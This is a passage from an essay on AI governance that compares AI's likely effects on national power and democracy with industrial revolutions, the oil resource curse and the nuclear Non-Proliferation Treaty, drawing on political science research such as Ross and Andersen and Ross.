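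If Ding is right, schools, technical standards and the skills of ordinary companies may affect a country's power more than a few months' lead in AI models. This fits Leicht and Ball's advice that middle powers should concentrate on using AI well. Ding's view also weakens the argument that rivalry requires a country to put its best researchers and chips into one project, because a project that kept its models secret would do little for hospitals or factories.

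Ding bases his argument mainly on three industrial revolutions, and each country's rise had many other causes, including America's size and resources. He explains economic leadership over several decades, not the ability to disable a rival within months. His theory is also about power among countries, not within them. A country could spread AI through every business and government office while a few people owned the businesses and controlled the government.

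### Oil and the governments that collected the money

Economists and political scientists who study oil have examined whether a government neglects its citizens' wishes when it no longer needs their taxes, a question very similar to the one in *The Intelligence Curse*. An autocrat with oil can keep taxes low and spend heavily on supporters. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

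Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in much more than oil. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they became more dependent on natural resources. Only 8 of the 53 countries they examined individually seemed to fit that pattern. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, more oil went with slightly more democracy.

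Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that comparing an oil country only with its own past can miss the harm. Many countries became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil producer could become slightly more democratic and still be much less democratic than it would have been without oil. Researchers need to compare it with countries that had no oil.

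They also argued that oil began to protect dictators only when governments started collecting most of the money. For much of the 20th century, a few foreign companies controlled production in poorer countries and kept most of the profit. In the 1970s, governments took over many of those companies' operations and negotiated better terms with others. According to one estimate, the government share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

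The data fit this account fairly well. Between 1940 and 1980, authoritarian countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratized more than twice as often. The difference was about fivefold when Andersen and Ross limited the oil producers to countries whose output was worth at least $500 a person each year.

The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross scored democracy from 0 to 100 and estimated the effect on that score of a rise in annual oil income of about $2,600 a person. The estimated fall over five years was one point if they assumed that the change began in 1980, and 4.7 points if they assumed 1984. They lacked reliable data on when each government took control of its oil, so they couldn't prove that government control was the cause. After 1984, oil explained only about 3% of the variation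 over time in how democratic oil-producing countries were. Oil seems to make a transition to democracy less likely without coming close to determining a country's politics.

If this explanation is right, the same resource had different political effects depending on who received the proceeds, as the distribution thesis predicts. But the details complicate the case for taxing AI companies heavily. Taking profits from a few foreign companies spread the money among more countries, but it also strengthened rulers against their own citizens. A government that collected most of the profits from AI could likewise distribute them to every citizen or use them to fund the secret police.

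Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided this. Companies found large oil deposits there in 1969, long after the country adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913. The government taxed the profits heavily, founded a state oil company and later put much of the revenue into a public investment fund. Voters, courts and a free press could check what politicians did with the money. Norway fits the wider evidence, since Andersen and Ross report that studies find no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic.

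Norway was also rich, peaceful and well governed in other ways, so we can't credit the order of events alone. Most Norwegians also continued to work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so their government still needed them even though it received a great deal of oil money.

### Why few countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. Countries began signing the main agreement to limit their spread, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals. Nearly every country has joined it.

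Several conditions helped:

- The two rivals wanted the same thing. Each had enough weapons to deter the other, and neither wanted its allies or neighbours to start a war that could draw it in. Milner and Solstad cite the Cold War as an example of how two states that hold most of the power can cooperate to keep a technology from others.
- Governments could watch the materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can visit.
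- Countries without the bomb got something in return. The treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power, and many American and Soviet allies were already under a superpower's protection.
- Giving up the bomb did not make a country poorer. West Germany and Japan became two of the world's richest economies without it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has clear limits. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining it, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. The treaty also did not stop the superpowers from expanding their combined arsenals, which peaked at more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Separate agreements, such as the now-expired New START, later helped reduce those arsenals.

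The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still strong evidence that rules on a decisive technology can survive intense rivalry. Some states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. But the treaty kept power concentrated. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers and asked everyone else to abstain, so it isn't an example of rivals agreeing to share a powerful weapon widely. The rivals agreed on limits partly because those limits protected their own position. The treaty also committed the five to negotiate towards disarmament, but the other members have never been able to make them disarm completely.

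### Applying these cases to AI

AI could spread much faster than the technologies in these studies. Even during the periods of stronger rivalry that Milner and Solstad describe, use per person of the typical technology took about 13 years to double. Copying an AI model is far quicker, although building data centres and robots and changing working habits take longer. Milner and Solstad's finding that threatened governments push technology past domestic opposition probably applies quite well to AI. It is less certain that other countries could catch up as they did with railways, because a frontier developer can refuse to sell access to its models or withdraw it later, whereas a country that bought a locomotive could keep it.

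Speed also limits what Ding's cases can tell us about AI. If companies and governments need decades to reorganise around AI, a country with many competent users may overtake one with slightly better models, as the United States did with machine tools. But none of the technologies Ding studied could improve itself. If AI can, an intelligence explosion might give its inventor a decisive lead before widespread use mattered.

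British workers eventually benefited from machines because factories still needed people to run them. Allen argues that this need is why more investment raised wages, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers could strike or vote for reform while employers depended on them. AI that only changes which tasks people do could benefit workers too, perhaps after a similarly painful delay. In the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, more investment would not necessarily raise wages.

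Oil is a closer comparison for that case because it brings in a lot of money with few workers. It probably understates the danger in autocracies, because an oil-rich ruler still has to pay soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may change sides, while AI might replace many of them. The finding that oil does little harm to established democracies on average is encouraging, but no democracy has yet had to survive on revenue that required almost none of its citizens to work. The survival of voting rights after conscription ended is also an imperfect guide, because AI could remove several kinds of leverage at once.

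The nuclear treaty applies least well to AI as a whole, because AI is useful in almost every business. A country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind economically, a risk that did not come with giving up the bomb. The comparison works better for large data centres that train frontier models, because inspectors could find and monitor them much as Plan A proposes. It works much less well for finished models, because inspectors can look for a plant that enriches uranium but would struggle to find every group of 16 chips running a copy of Kimi K3.
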